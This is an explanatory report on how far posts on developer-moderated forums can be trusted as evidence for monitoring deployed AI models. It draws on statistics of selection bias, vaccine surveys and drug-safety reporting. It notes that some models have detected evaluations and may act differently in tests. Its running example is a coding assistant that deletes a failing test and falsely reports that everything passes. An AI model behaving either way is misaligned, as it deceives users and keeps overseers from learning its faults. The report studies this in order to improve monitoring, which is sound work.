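# How reliable is user feedback from forums that AI developers moderate themselves?

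## How AI developers use user forums to monitor released models

Post-deployment monitoring means watching how an AI model behaves, and what effects it has, after its release. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google use several kinds of evidence, from automatic records of use to user complaints. Many complaints appear in public, on forums, chat servers such as Discord, and issue trackers, which are lists of reported bugs. Developers run many of these places themselves. In a developer-moderated community, the developer can remove, hide, merge or redirect posts about its own product, and outsiders can then read only what remains.

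The public posts on a developer's forum matter for safety because they are one of the few sources of information about a model's faults that people outside the company can consult. How closely these posts reflect users' experiences depends first on how complaints reach the forum.

### Why testing misses faults

Developers test a model before release, often at length, but users still find faults. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) give several reasons in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, which they wrote for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), drawing on 87 papers and three workshops with more than 250 participants. Most tests take place in controlled settings, which cannot reproduce the variety of real use. A model may also answer the same input differently each time, so one good result is weak evidence about the next run. Some models have also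 detected that they were being evaluated, so they may behave differently in tests.

Developers can also miss a fault in testing because it is rare. If a fault appears once in 100,000 conversations, a developer who runs 10,000 test conversations has about a 10% chance of seeing it at least once. If the public then has ten million conversations a day, about 100 people a day will encounter it.

Developers' evaluations can also miss more common faults. In September 2025 Anthropic traced complaints about its Claude models to three bugs. *Anthropic*, a blog post by Simon Willison, quotes the company's explanation that its evaluations had missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A user who watches Claude work would notice such mistakes, which a test that scores only the final result would miss. When users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, complained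 of worse results in early 2026, Anthropic again could not at first reproduce the faults in its evaluations or its employees' own use.

### The channels

Anthropic's *Data usage* page describes several ways that Claude Code collects feedback inside the product. Users sometimes see the question "How is Claude doing this session?", and Anthropic stores only the rating they give. They may then see a request to let Anthropic look at the transcript, and those who agree upload the conversation and the session's raw log. The `/feedback` command sends Anthropic the full conversation, including code. It can also open an issue in a public repository on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

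Some users have less access to these channels. For people who reach Claude through the cloud services of Amazon, Google or Microsoft, Anthropic turns `/feedback` off by default but leaves the satisfaction survey on, so they can easily give a score but have no ready command for describing what went wrong. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company does not train its models on business customers' chats by default but may train on chats they report as feedback, so a firm with confidential code might well choose not to report any.

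Outside the product there are more routes, and they differ in what they carry and in who else can see it.

| Channel | What reaches the developer | Who else can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Rating or thumbs button | A score, sometimes with the conversation | Nobody |
| Bug command | The whole conversation | Nobody, unless the user also opens a public issue |
| Support ticket | The user's description and account details | Nobody |
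| The developer's own forum, Discord server or issue tracker | The user's description and any logs the user adds | The public or the server's members, while the post stays up |
| Subreddits and social media | The same, if staff go looking | The public |
| Usage logs | Conversations and product events, with or without a complaint | Nobody, except researchers whom the developer admits |
| Incident databases | Descriptions of individual cases | The public |

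Usage logs, the developer's own records of conversations and product events, do not depend on users deciding to complain, and they can cover many conversations. *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations*, by Captain Compliance, describes a pilot in which Anthropic gave three outside research groups access to aggregate findings from about 250,000 conversations each. But logs cannot fully replace other sources of feedback. They show what a user typed and how the model responded, but often not whether the response harmed the user. Rao and colleagues note that the developers of Clio, Anthropic's tool for analysing conversations in bulk, acknowledge that it cannot determine what a user intended.

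Privacy rules also limit monitoring, so developers need both user complaints and logs. In the passage Willison quotes, Anthropic says its internal controls restrict engineers' access to conversations, particularly those that users have not reported as feedback. Engineers may therefore know that something is wrong but be unable to open the conversations in which it happened. A report made through the product includes the conversation, but a forum post usually doesn't. For this reason, OpenAI Developer Community's *Read this before posting a new question* asks people reporting bugs to supply a timestamp, the model version and, where relevant, a request ID, which identifies one exchange with the model.

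The outside bodies are the weakest part of this system. Several trackers record AI incidents, including one run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), one at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and the AI Incident Database, but each uses its own criteria for what counts as an incident. One participant in the NIST workshops complained that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage, and a chatbot's bad advice to one person seldom makes the news.

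### Who controls a community

The most important difference among these communities is who can remove posts. Developers can remove posts on forums they own, but not on independent sites, such as general technology forums, whose operators have no tie to the product. Volunteer communities, including many subreddits, fall between the two, and in some of them company employees also take part or have moderator powers.

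OpenAI's developer forum belongs to the first group, though day to day it looks more like the third. Under OpenAI's *Guidelines*, staff and community members run the forum together, and the company may remove content from any of its online spaces "at will and without notice". The pinned post for newcomers nonetheless calls the forum "community-run" and warns that OpenAI's staff may never reply. A member's guide, *Are you new here, or is something unclear?*, adds that the moderators are volunteers.

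*Complete and Ongoing History of the OpenAI Developer Community*, a thread on the forum, lists six of those moderators and describes their work as moving misplaced topics, removing spam, separating real bugs from support requests, and passing on to OpenAI the problems they have reproduced. The account is affectionate, and its signature credits an AI model, GPT-5.6, so it is better evidence of how the forum presents itself than of how well the arrangement works. Still, it describes a way for posts to reach OpenAI that the official rules leave out. Neither the guidelines nor the pinned post names a team at OpenAI that reads the forum.

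The OpenAI Developer Community has also changed its rules about what users can post. An older reply beneath the pinned post says that a bot will hide questions about ChatGPT and direct users to Discord. In mid-2026 the forum still described its ChatGPT category as unsuitable for support questions about the app, but the pinned post now says that ChatGPT bug reports are welcome in the appropriate category. A count of ChatGPT complaints on this forum over several years would therefore partly reflect changes in the rules.

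Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, also has its own forum. In the rules, Cursor invites "specific and constructive" criticism and warns that moderators will remove vague rants. Moderators may also remove duplicates, gather discussion of a major update into one "megathread", and delete any content for any reason. The rules do not specify who the moderators are or who at the company reads the posts.

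Google's Gemini team monitors and discusses issues mainly on the company's AI developer forum, although Google also has a Discord server with a Gemini channel. On a separate forum for developers, Google's community guidelines give the power of removal to Google and to forum staff who work with it.

Anthropic's community page, *Where problem solvers think together*, directs users to an official Discord server for developers and to a subreddit, and Claude Code has a public issue tracker. The largest venue may be the subreddit r/ClaudeAI, which has roughly 1.3 million members. Anthropic neither controls nor operates it, according to the subreddit's description as reproduced in The Hive Index's *About r/ClaudeAI*. The moderators of such a subreddit also filter feedback through their own rules and preferences, but unlike Anthropic, they do not sell the product.

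### From a user's screen to a safety team

Suppose a programmer asks a coding assistant to repair a failing test, and the assistant deletes the test and reports that everything now passes. A safety team would want to know about this, because the model has misled its user about its work. Five things have to happen for the team to learn of it through a forum.

A programmer can report that a model removed a test only if they notice it. The model's success message looks like any other, so they would have to read through the changed files to see that the test is gone. Users can also easily miss a false statement that pleases them, whereas crashes and refusals are obvious.

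The programmer then has to decide that posting is worth the trouble. According to research by Dai and others, cited by Rao and colleagues, people stay silent because reporting takes too much effort or because they do not know they can report. One practitioner at a workshop thought that most people also ignore pop-up surveys and that only unhappy users answer them, but this was an impression rather than a measurement.

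The third step is choosing where to report the problem. Another workshop participant, who presumably knew more about the subject than most users, was still unsure where to report a model's behaviour as opposed to an ordinary security flaw. Our programmer could write to support, use the bug command, open an issue or complain on Reddit, but only some of these leave a public record. OpenAI refuses to handle account suspensions and appeals on its public forum, which is reasonable because they involve private details. As a result, a user wrongly banned by an automated safety system has to argue the case in private, and the complaint stays out of the public record.

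If the programmer does choose the developer's forum, moderators may still remove the post. A careful account with steps to reproduce the fault will probably stay up. But "It lies about the tests" might count as a vague rant under Cursor's rules, and the tenth careful account of the same fault might count as a duplicate. Removing such posts can be a reasonable way to keep a forum tidy, but it can also destroy information, because a monitor learns more from ten independent reports of a fault than from one.

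Last, somebody has to read the post, believe it and pass it to the right people. On OpenAI's forum the first reader may be a volunteer, and a volunteer who forwards faults that can be reproduced will forward fewer intermittent ones. Company staff then have to notice the report among everything else they receive. Anthropic found early complaints about Claude Code in 2026 hard to tell apart from the normal variation in user feedback. Even an attentive product engineer may log the deleted test as a coding bug and fix it without telling a safety team. None of the forum rules described above explains how a post would get from the product engineer to the safety team.

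The chance that a user's experience of a fault reaches the safety team is *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄ × *p*₅, where *p*₁ is the chance that the user notices the fault, *p*₂ is the chance that a user who has noticed it decides to report it, and so on through the five steps. As an invented example, suppose the five chances are 0.9, 0.3, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.6 for a crash, and 0.1, 0.1, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.3 for a false claim of success. The team would then receive about 12 reports for every 100 crashes and about 9 for every 10,000 false claims. Even if users met the two faults equally often, the team would receive about 130 reports of crashes for each report of a false claim. A developer can tolerate a channel that loses most reports if it loses all kinds at a similar rate, but this channel probably loses some kinds more often than others.

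### What the EU and NIST texts ask for

Article 72 of the EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to monitor them after release by collecting and analysing data on their performance throughout their lifetime. Stephenson Harwood's *Neural Network* (2026) reported that the Council of the European Union approved a revised timetable for the Act on 29 June 2026. The high-risk rules now start in December 2027 at the earliest.

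For the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, the more useful text is the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, which developers sign voluntarily. By February 2026 the chapter had 29 signatories, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, according to *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026), a compliance newsletter. It covers models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones, whose failures could harm society on a large scale. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, lists eleven examples of monitoring methods that signatories must take into account. The first three are end-user feedback, reporting channels, which may be anonymous, and incident report forms. The seventh is monitoring software repositories, known malware, public forums and social media "for patterns of use".

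The Code names both user feedback and public forums, but it requires rather little use of either. The methods are examples, so a signatory that considers them and relies mainly on its logs could argue that it has complied. The phrase about patterns of use also suggests looking for how people use a model, including misuse, more than for complaints about how it affects them. Measure 3.5, which contains the list, sets no standard for the quality of feedback. A developer need not disclose what it deletes from its own forum, or check whether the people who post there resemble the model's users.

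A passage in the Code about serious incidents is also relevant to moderation. Samwald and colleagues warn that information about what may have led to such an incident "is often dispersed and may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented" before a company learns of the incident, and they conclude that signatories need to keep track of relevant information beforehand. Deleted forum posts are an obvious example, although the Code does not mention them.

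The European Commission's AI Office has recently focused on logs. On 17 July 2026 it met the signatories and presented ways that analysing how people use a model can support monitoring after release. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026), a short summary of the meeting, contains nothing about forums or complaints.

In NIST's March 2026 report, which imposes no duties on anyone, Rao and colleagues sort monitoring into six categories: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. They place the difficulty of collecting and judging user feedback under human factors. That category took up a larger share of the discussion in the workshops than of the published literature, so the people who do this work seem to give it more attention than researchers do. The report recommends no method for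 reading a forum and leaves open how to reduce the burden that monitoring places on end users.

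## Three monitoring tasks and how bias affects each

A developer may read its forum to answer three questions about a fault: whether it exists (detection), what share of users encounter it (estimation), and whether that share is growing, for example after a new version of the model comes out (trend monitoring). If a coding assistant sometimes deletes a failing test and reports success, a safety team needs detection to open an investigation, estimation to decide how urgent the fault is, and trend monitoring to learn whether a fix has worked.

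Users who encounter a fault often have more reason to post than users for whom everything works. This makes the fault easier to detect, but it makes estimates of how common the fault is unreliable. If the tendency to post stays constant, it causes only limited distortion in the fault's trend over time.

### Estimating how common a fault is

Suppose a model has 10 million users and 1% of them, or 100,000 people, encounter a certain fault. Over a month, 20,000 users post on the developer's forum. Users who encountered the fault post at a rate of 1.09% and the rest at 0.19%, so about 1,089 of the posters encountered it and 18,911 did not. Someone who treated the posters as typical users would conclude that 5.4% of users encounter the fault, more than five times the true figure. These numbers are invented, but the same calculation applies to any forum.

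The number of posts would also make the wrong answer look precise. The standard formula for the margin of error assumes a random sample and accounts only for chance differences between samples. For a sample of 20,000, it gives a margin of about 0.3 percentage points, so a monitor might feel too sure that the true figure lay between 5.1% and 5.8%.

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact formula for the whole error:

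error of the sample mean = *ρ* × √((1 − *f*)/*f*) × *σ*

Here *f* is the share of the population in the data, which is 0.002 in the example. The standard deviation, *σ*, measures how much people's experiences vary. For a yes-or-no experience that a share *p* of people have, it equals √(*p*(1 − *p*)), or about 0.0995 here. The data defect correlation, *ρ*, is the correlation across all users between having the experience and appearing in the data. It is positive if affected users are more likely to post than others, negative if they are less likely, and zero if they are equally likely.

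We can derive Meng's formula by giving each user a 1 if they post and a 0 if they don't. The gap between the posters' average experience and everyone's average experience equals the covariance between this number and the experience, divided by *f*. A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of the posting number is √(*f*(1 − *f*)). Dividing by *f* gives the formula. The derivation doesn't depend on why people post, so the formula holds for any forum, as long as the data record people's experiences correctly.

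The correlation in the example is only 0.02, less than the 0.05 that another statistician, cited by Meng, called "extremely modest". But the forum contains so few of the users that the middle term is about 22.3, and 0.02 × 22.3 × 0.0995 gives 0.044, the 4.4 points of error. In a random sample from the same 10 million users, the correlation would typically be around 0.0003, small enough to cancel the effect of the middle term.

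Meng also converts the error into an effective sample size, the size of a random sample that would be equally accurate on average. It is roughly *f*/(1 − *f*) divided by *ρ*², which gives five. The 20,000 posts are therefore about as accurate for estimating how common the fault is as asking five randomly chosen users. About 95% of the time, none of those five would have encountered the fault.

More posts would not make the estimate more accurate. If every user became twice as likely to post, the forum would have 40,000 posters, but the estimate would still be 5.4% and only as accurate as one from a random sample of five. Only the margin of error would shrink. Meng uses the term "Big Data Paradox" for this tendency of more data to make people more confident in a wrong answer.

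A small correlation can also hide the opposite problem. If none of the 100,000 affected users posted, the correlation would be about −0.0045, which is closer to zero than 0.02, even though the forum would contain no trace of the fault. When few people have an experience and few people post, the correlation cannot go far below zero, so a monitor has to judge it against the lowest and highest values it could take. Meng derives these limits for yes-or-no experiences.

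### A test on vaccine surveys

Nobody can calculate the data defect correlation from a forum alone, because the data include only people who posted. The calculation needs a reliable figure for the whole population. Researchers had one in 2021, when the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was counting COVID-19 vaccinations. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared the CDC's count of adults who had received a first dose with estimates from three surveys.

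| Survey | Typical number of responses | Overestimate in mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | 250,000 a week | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 every two weeks | 14 points |
| Axios–Ipsos | 1,000 per round | 4 points |

The largest survey was the least accurate. Harvard Gazette's *Vaccination surveys fell victim to big data paradox, Harvard researchers say* (2021) reports that it put vaccine uptake at 70% when the CDC's figure was 53%. Bradley and colleagues calculated that in April 2021 the survey's 250,000 weekly responses were only as informative as a random sample of fewer than ten people. The smallest survey's margin of error included the CDC's figure in 10 of 11 rounds.

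Small size does not explain the Axios–Ipsos survey's accuracy, since two of the three other small or medium-sized online surveys that Bradley and colleagues checked missed the CDC's figure. Axios–Ipsos drew its participants from a panel recruited by post from a list of home addresses, and the polling company gave tablets and internet access to panel members who had no internet at home. Delphi–Facebook could reach only active Facebook users. Its respondents included far too few people without a college degree, and it did not adjust for education.

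This result is a reason to be wary of percentages taken from a forum. Both large surveys missed by 14 points or more, even though they invited people systematically, asked everyone the same question and adjusted the answers for age and sex. None of this happens on a forum. Bradley and colleagues also mention a case closer to a forum, in which nobody was invited to answer. In February 2013 a Google service that estimated flu from people's searches predicted more than twice as many cases of flu-like illness as the CDC did. These cases don't show how large the correlation is on an AI developer's forum. It could be larger or smaller than 0.02 and will differ from fault to fault.

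The formula also leaves out errors in what people report. Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), who ran the Delphi–Facebook survey, replied to an earlier draft of the criticism in *Big data, big problems*. They point out that the data defect correlation loses its plain meaning when people's answers are wrong. In one of their examples, half the population is vaccinated, only vaccinated people respond, and half of those misread the question. The survey then gives the right answer, 50%, because two serious errors cancel out. Forum posts are full of such errors. The worked example treated every poster who did not mention the fault as someone who had not encountered it, but a user who complains about prices may have encountered it too. Other users blame the model for mistakes in their own code.

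### Detecting that a fault exists

A fault can be detected if one affected user reports it and someone believes the report, even if the posters do not resemble other users. If *k* users encounter a fault and each independently reports it with probability *q*, the chance that nobody reports it is (1 − *q*)ᵏ.

Suppose a new version of the model introduces a fault that 500 people have encountered so far. If they post at the 1.09% rate from the worked example, the chance that none of them reports it is about 0.4%. If they were no more likely to post than the average user, at 0.2%, that chance would be about 37%. Users' eagerness to complain made the estimate five times too high, but it also makes the developer far less likely to miss the fault.

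Detection fails when *q* is very low. In the previous section's invented example, *q* was about 12% for a crash and 0.09% for a false claim of success. At those rates, a safety team would have a 95% chance of hearing about the crash once about 25 people had encountered it, but about 3,300 people would have to encounter the false claim for the team to have the same chance of hearing about it.

Drug safety offers real examples of such differences. In Britain, doctors and patients can report suspected side effects to the medicines regulator through its Yellow Card scheme. *Visual Impairment Owing to Adverse Drug Reaction* checked which cases of sight loss had reached the scheme. Of the permanent cases, the scheme had received both linked to amiodarone, a heart drug, and both linked to quinine, but only one of the seven linked to ethambutol, a tuberculosis drug. These numbers are tiny, but doctors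 already knew that all three drugs could damage sight, so ignorance of the side effect is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Ranking the three drugs by number of reports would have put ethambutol last, although it had the most cases.

The formula also assumes that users decide independently whether to report, which is often false. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a forum's rules send all reports of a certain fault to private support, and that otherwise each affected user posts with probability 2.18%. The average probability that an affected user posts is still 1.09%, but the chance of seeing no public report is now at least 50%, however many people encounter the fault. Something similar happens if a fault mainly affects firms whose staff are not allowed to discuss their work in public.

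If a report does appear, it can prove that the fault exists, because one real case is enough. How common the fault is depends on all 10 million users, and the 20,000 posts provide no information about the 9.98 million who did not post.

Aronson and Hauben (2006), in *Anecdotes that provide definitive evidence*, list four kinds of drug side effect that one well-documented case can establish with little or no doubt. In the first, a laboratory finds that the object causing harm, such as a kidney stone, is made almost entirely of the drug. In the second, the place or pattern of an injury points to the drug, as when mouth ulcers form where a patient has held an aspirin. In the third, doctors can reproduce the damage in a test. In the fourth, a patient's infection turns out to come from the same organism that is in the product. Even in these cases, they add, researchers would need independent data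 to measure the risk.

Regulators do act on such evidence. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, found that the supporting evidence consisted of anecdotal reports in 72% of cases. *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs* examined 95 products withdrawn after deaths and found that only eight of the decisions were based on randomized comparisons. These figures show that a few reports can be enough to prompt action, but not that every withdrawal was correct. The second study describes the evidence as poor on the whole and suggests that regulators often acted as a precaution.

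The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) makes the same distinction between detection and estimation. It warns that nobody can calculate how often a side effect occurs from its voluntary reports, because it does not receive a report of every case and cannot be certain that the product caused the reported cases. Yet US law requires the agency to screen those reports for signs of new risks, according to FDA's *New safety information or potential signals*.

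A kidney stone made of a drug is strong evidence that the drug caused it, even in a single patient. The closest equivalent for an AI model is a complete record of what happened. If an assistant deleted a test and claimed success, a user could post the session log containing the claim and the project's version history showing the deletion. If the developer can match the log to its own records, it doesn't matter how unusual the poster is. Readers outside the company can't make that check, so they have to try to reproduce the fault. Failed attempts prove little if the fault is intermittent.

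### Telling whether a fault is growing

The number of reports visible on a forum is the number of affected users, multiplied by the chance that each of them posts, multiplied by the share of those posts that moderators leave up. If the chance of posting and the share left up stay the same, reports rise and fall in proportion to the number of affected users. In the worked example, if the share of users who meet the fault doubles from 1% to 2%, the number of affected posters also doubles, from 1,089 to 2,178. A monitor who did not know the true rate could still correctly conclude that the fault had become twice as common.

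The same monitor would overstate the rise by measuring it in percentage points. The affected share of posters would grow from 5.4% to 10.4%, a rise of five points, when the real rise was one point. A constant bias preserves a trend's direction and, roughly, its proportions, but it can greatly exaggerate its size in percentage points.

In the argument over the vaccine surveys, Reinhart and Tibshirani defended the Delphi–Facebook survey by saying they had designed it to track changes, which it could do if its bias stayed constant or changed slowly. They also showed that an error can grow even if nobody's habits change. In their model, half the population is more willing both to get vaccinated and to answer surveys. With the numbers they chose, the survey's result is always 1.2 times the true rate, so it is three points too high when the true rate is 15% and twelve points too high when the true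 rate is 60%. Reinhart and Tibshirani also found that the survey and the CDC's count moved closely together over time in almost every state. That test is fairly easy to pass, though, because the share of people who have ever had a first dose can only go up, whereas the rate of a software fault can also go down.

Bradley and colleagues replied in the published paper that the two large surveys had also overestimated how fast vaccination was rising. Yang, Dempsey and colleagues (2024) help to reconcile the two positions in *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*. They found that the US survey's estimate of the vaccination rate in a given week was typically as accurate as a random sample of 15 people, while its estimate of the change from one week to the next was as accurate as a random sample of about 10,000. The typical error was 12.8 percentage points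 for the rate and 0.7 points for the weekly change. But the true rate was rising by only about 3.5 points a week, so the survey still overstated the pace by roughly a fifth, and small weekly errors in the same direction add up. The survey could show whether vaccination was speeding up or slowing down, but it was a poor guide to the share of people vaccinated.

All of this depends on people's habits staying the same, and sometimes they change. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data*, a study of 34 German surveys, found that seven of the eight conducted in the first half of 2021 underestimated the vaccination rate, while at least 23 of the 26 later ones overestimated it. Joining those results into one trend line would show a steeper rise than really took place. Since these were different surveys, the reversal may partly reflect differences in how researchers ran them. But a forum changes in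 the same way as people join and leave.

Drug regulators have seen reporting habits shift too. The FDA lists publicity and how long a product has been on the market among the factors that affect whether people report a side effect. Of the four reports of optic nerve damage from ethambutol that the Yellow Card scheme had received since 1963, three came in the last five years. *Visual Impairment Owing to Adverse Drug Reaction* takes this as a sign that doctors had failed to report earlier cases, although the count alone would suggest that the drug had become more dangerous.

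Developers most want to read a trend just after they release a new version, when posting habits are also likely to change. A release brings in new users, attracts press coverage and gives regular members a reason to look for faults. If the extra attention makes affected users 50% more likely to post, the count in the worked example rises from 1,089 to about 1,630 with no change in the model. Missing a real change is more dangerous. If the fault becomes twice as common in the same month that moderators start merging half of the reports into existing threads, the number of separate reports stays at 1,089.

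## Who joins, who posts and who stays silent

A forum holds the experiences of people who took up a product, kept using it and then chose to write about it. Researchers who study shop reviews have identified two biases in this process. Acquisition bias arises because people who expect to dislike a product do not take it up, so they never review it. Under-reporting bias arises because people with moderate experiences post less often than people with extreme ones. Together, they can produce a J-shaped distribution of ratings, with many at the top, some at the bottom and few in between.

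The J-shaped distribution of ratings in shops makes products look better than they are. AI developers' forums often look hostile instead, so researchers need to study which users post where before applying findings about reviews to these forums.

### How shop reviews get their J shape

Hu, Pavlou and Zhang (2007), in *Why do Online Product Reviews have a J-shaped Distribution?*, collected more than four million Amazon ratings of books, DVDs and videos in 2005. Reviewers gave four or five stars in 78% of book ratings, 73% of DVD ratings and 72% of video ratings. When a product averaged three stars, its reviewers usually disagreed sharply about it.

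To test whether people's tastes really are that extreme, Hu and colleagues gave 66 students the same CD, *Mr. A–Z*, and asked all of them to rate it on a website that resembled Amazon's. The 60 students who did so gave ratings that had a single peak and averaged 3.12, with only 3% giving five stars and 7% giving one. On Amazon, the same CD averaged 3.54, with almost half of the ratings at five stars and 17% at one.

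The experiment had only 60 students, so 3% is two people. Because the students had chosen neither to buy the CD nor to review it, the experiment removed both biases at once and can't show how much each contributed.

A later experiment isolated under-reporting. Schoenmueller, Netzer and Stahl (2018), in *The Extreme Distribution of Online Reviews*, asked about 300 master's students to review a restaurant or a book. One group had to review the last one they had visited or read, while the other chose one they had reviewed before or would be most likely to review. The group with a choice gave significantly more one- and five-star ratings. Ratings in the first group peaked at four stars, perhaps because people mostly pick restaurants and books they expect to like. That would be acquisition bias, which the experiment did not remove because both groups reviewed things they had experienced.

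Schoenmueller and colleagues also compared more than 280 million reviews from 25 platforms. They measured *polarity*, the share of ratings at the two ends of the scale. If people chose stars at random on a five-star scale, polarity would be 40%, so the researchers call a platform polar if its polarity is higher than that. More than two thirds of the platforms were polar, including Amazon and Airbnb, but MovieLens, RateBeer and Netflix averaged below 30%. Platforms whose reviewers each wrote many reviews tended to be less polar, and the number of reviews per reviewer alone accounted for 39% of the variation in polarity.

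The same pattern appeared within Yelp, where infrequent reviewers gave one or five stars 57% of the time and frequent reviewers of the same restaurants did so 36% of the time. Someone who reviews nearly every meal can't be very selective about which ones to review. The equivalent on an AI forum would be a member who reports most sessions, good or bad, and such members are probably rare. Ratings were polarized even among the first reviews of books and restaurants, so the influence of earlier reviews cannot be the only cause.

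Sites that sold products or took a fee from each sale also had more polar and more positive ratings than sites that only provided information. Schoenmueller and colleagues suggest that commercial sites have an incentive to display praise. But 25 platforms that differ in many other ways are too few to show that the business model caused the difference.

### A worked example

Suppose 1,000 people use a product, and their opinions are spread evenly around three stars. The people with the strongest opinions post most often.

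| Stars | Users | Share who post | Posts | Posts after half of the one- and two-star users leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10% | 10 | 5 |
| 2 | 200 | 2% | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 400 | 1% | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 200 | 3% | 6 | 6 |
| 5 | 100 | 15% | 15 | 15 |
| Total | 1,000 | 3.9% | 39 | 32 |
| Average rating | 3.0 | | 3.3 | 3.75 |

The posted ratings average 3.3, but the users' true average is 3.0. Almost two thirds of the posts give one or five stars, compared with a fifth of the users. If half of the one- and two-star users give up on the product before posting, the posted average rises to 3.75, while the true average among the remaining users rises only to about 3.2. These figures are the same whether the missing people left early or never signed up.

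Hu and colleagues express the same idea in a formula. In their model, a product has quality *q*, and people's opinions of it follow a bell curve around *q* with standard deviation *σ*. People buy the product only if their opinion of it is above the price, *p*. Buyers post only if their opinion is below a lower threshold, *a*, or above an upper threshold, *b*. The average posted rating is then *q* + Λ*σ*, where

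Λ = [φ(*b*′) − φ(*a*′) + φ(*p*′)] / [Φ(*a*′) − Φ(*p*′) + 1 − Φ(*b*′)]

*a*′, *b*′ and *p*′ are the distances of *a*, *b* and *p* from *q*, in standard deviations. φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a given point, and Φ is the share of people below that point. The bottom of the fraction is therefore the share of people who post.

Suppose buyers post if their opinion is more than one standard deviation from *q* in either direction. If everyone buys the product, φ(*p*′) is zero and the other two terms in the numerator cancel, so the average is exactly right even though nobody with a moderate opinion has posted. Suppose instead that the price keeps out everyone whose opinion is more than 1.5 standard deviations below *q*, which is about 7% of people. Λ then rises to about 0.52, which means that losing this group has raised the average by about half a standard deviation.

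The model assumes that people know before they buy how much they will like a product. Li and Hitt (2007), in *Self Selection and Information Role of Online Product Reviews*, separate what attracts a buyer, such as a book's author, from what the buyer discovers later. If the people attracted first also tend to like the product more, early reviews are too favourable and ratings fall over time. If they tend to like it less, early reviews are too harsh. Li and Hitt expect early reviews to be too favourable for computer games, because early buyers forgive defects, and too harsh for some commercial software, because early adopters may be very sensitive to defects.

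On the day an AI model is released, its users include both enthusiasts and programmers who give it their hardest problems. Some people use an assistant because their employer requires it, so acquisition bias removes fewer of the sceptics among them. Nobody can tell from the theory alone whether the first week of posts about a model will be too favourable or too critical.

### Why AI forums often look hostile

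People's reasons for writing feedback differ by channel. In *Voice of the Users*, Tizard, Rietz and Blincoe (2020) asked 1,040 software users whether they had ever written feedback about software online, and why. The table gives the share of writers in each channel who named each motive, and writers could name more than one.

| Motive | App stores | Product forums | Social media |
|---|---|---|---|
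| Getting help | 9% | 70% | 23% |
| Influencing improvements | 52% | 44% | 51% |
| Showing appreciation | 65% | 26% | 57% |
| Showing dissatisfaction | 35% | 16% | 38% |

App stores resemble Amazon in that most people who write there want to praise something. On product forums, most writers want help, and satisfied users have no problem to describe. If we change only the posting rates in the worked example, to 15%, 5%, 1%, 1% and 2% for users who would give the product one to five stars, the same 1,000 people write 33 posts with an average rating of about 2.0. Forum readers would think the product was poor, while app store readers would think it was fairly good.

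Few forum writers said they wanted to show dissatisfaction, though, so many posts about problems don't necessarily mean many angry users. Someone who asks why a request keeps failing may like the product and plan to keep using it.

Departures are harder to notice on a help forum. If half of the one- and two-star users in the adapted example leave before posting, the number of posts from unhappy users falls from 25 to about 12, and the average rating rises to 2.3. A developer might conclude that a fix had worked when the users with the problem had left.

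Evidence from AI products also suggests that the channel matters. In *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of Claude conversations, about 75% of thumbs ratings were positive. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) analysed what developers typed to a coding assistant called Cider Chat and found more strongly negative remarks than strongly positive ones. The products and users differ, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap comes from the channel. Still, it makes it risky to judge from one channel whether AI users are happy.

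Advice from research on shops can therefore fail on a forum. In its summary of work by Schoenmueller and colleagues, Columbia Business School advises shoppers to pay more attention to the number of reviews than to the ratings. Many reviews in a shop suggest that many people wanted the product, but many posts on a help forum could also mean that the product is faulty or badly documented.

### Two protests against OpenAI

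In November 2025 OpenAI held a public question session about its GPT-5.1 model on the subreddit r/OpenAI. The Decoder reported that within hours the thread had more than 1,300 downvotes and more than 1,200 comments, most of them sharply critical. Many people objected to a safety system that switched their conversations away from the model they had selected. They said it reacted to complaints about work, to emotional remarks with no suicidal intent and to fictional violence in *Dungeons & Dragons* games. Others wanted the older GPT-4o model back in its earlier form.

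ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, according to a figure cited by Sharma and colleagues. Even if a different person wrote each of the 1,200 comments in the thread, the commenters made up only about 1.5 of every million users. The Decoder argued that r/OpenAI consists mostly of engaged, technically skilled people, whereas most ChatGPT users never touch the model settings. Some figures from OpenAI support this. In August 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the share of people who used the slower "reasoning" models each day had recently risen from under 1% to 7% among free users, and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers (quoted in Willison, 2025). Before that rise, very few people used the model menu to switch to a reasoning model on a given day.

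The thread was still good evidence that the safety system sometimes intervened when it shouldn't have, but not of how often this happened. It was also likely to miss cases where the system should have intervened and didn't. People whom the system interrupts without reason can see the change of model and are annoyed by it, but a person in danger whom the system fails to recognise sees nothing unusual and is unlikely to complain in a question session that a safety feature stayed off.

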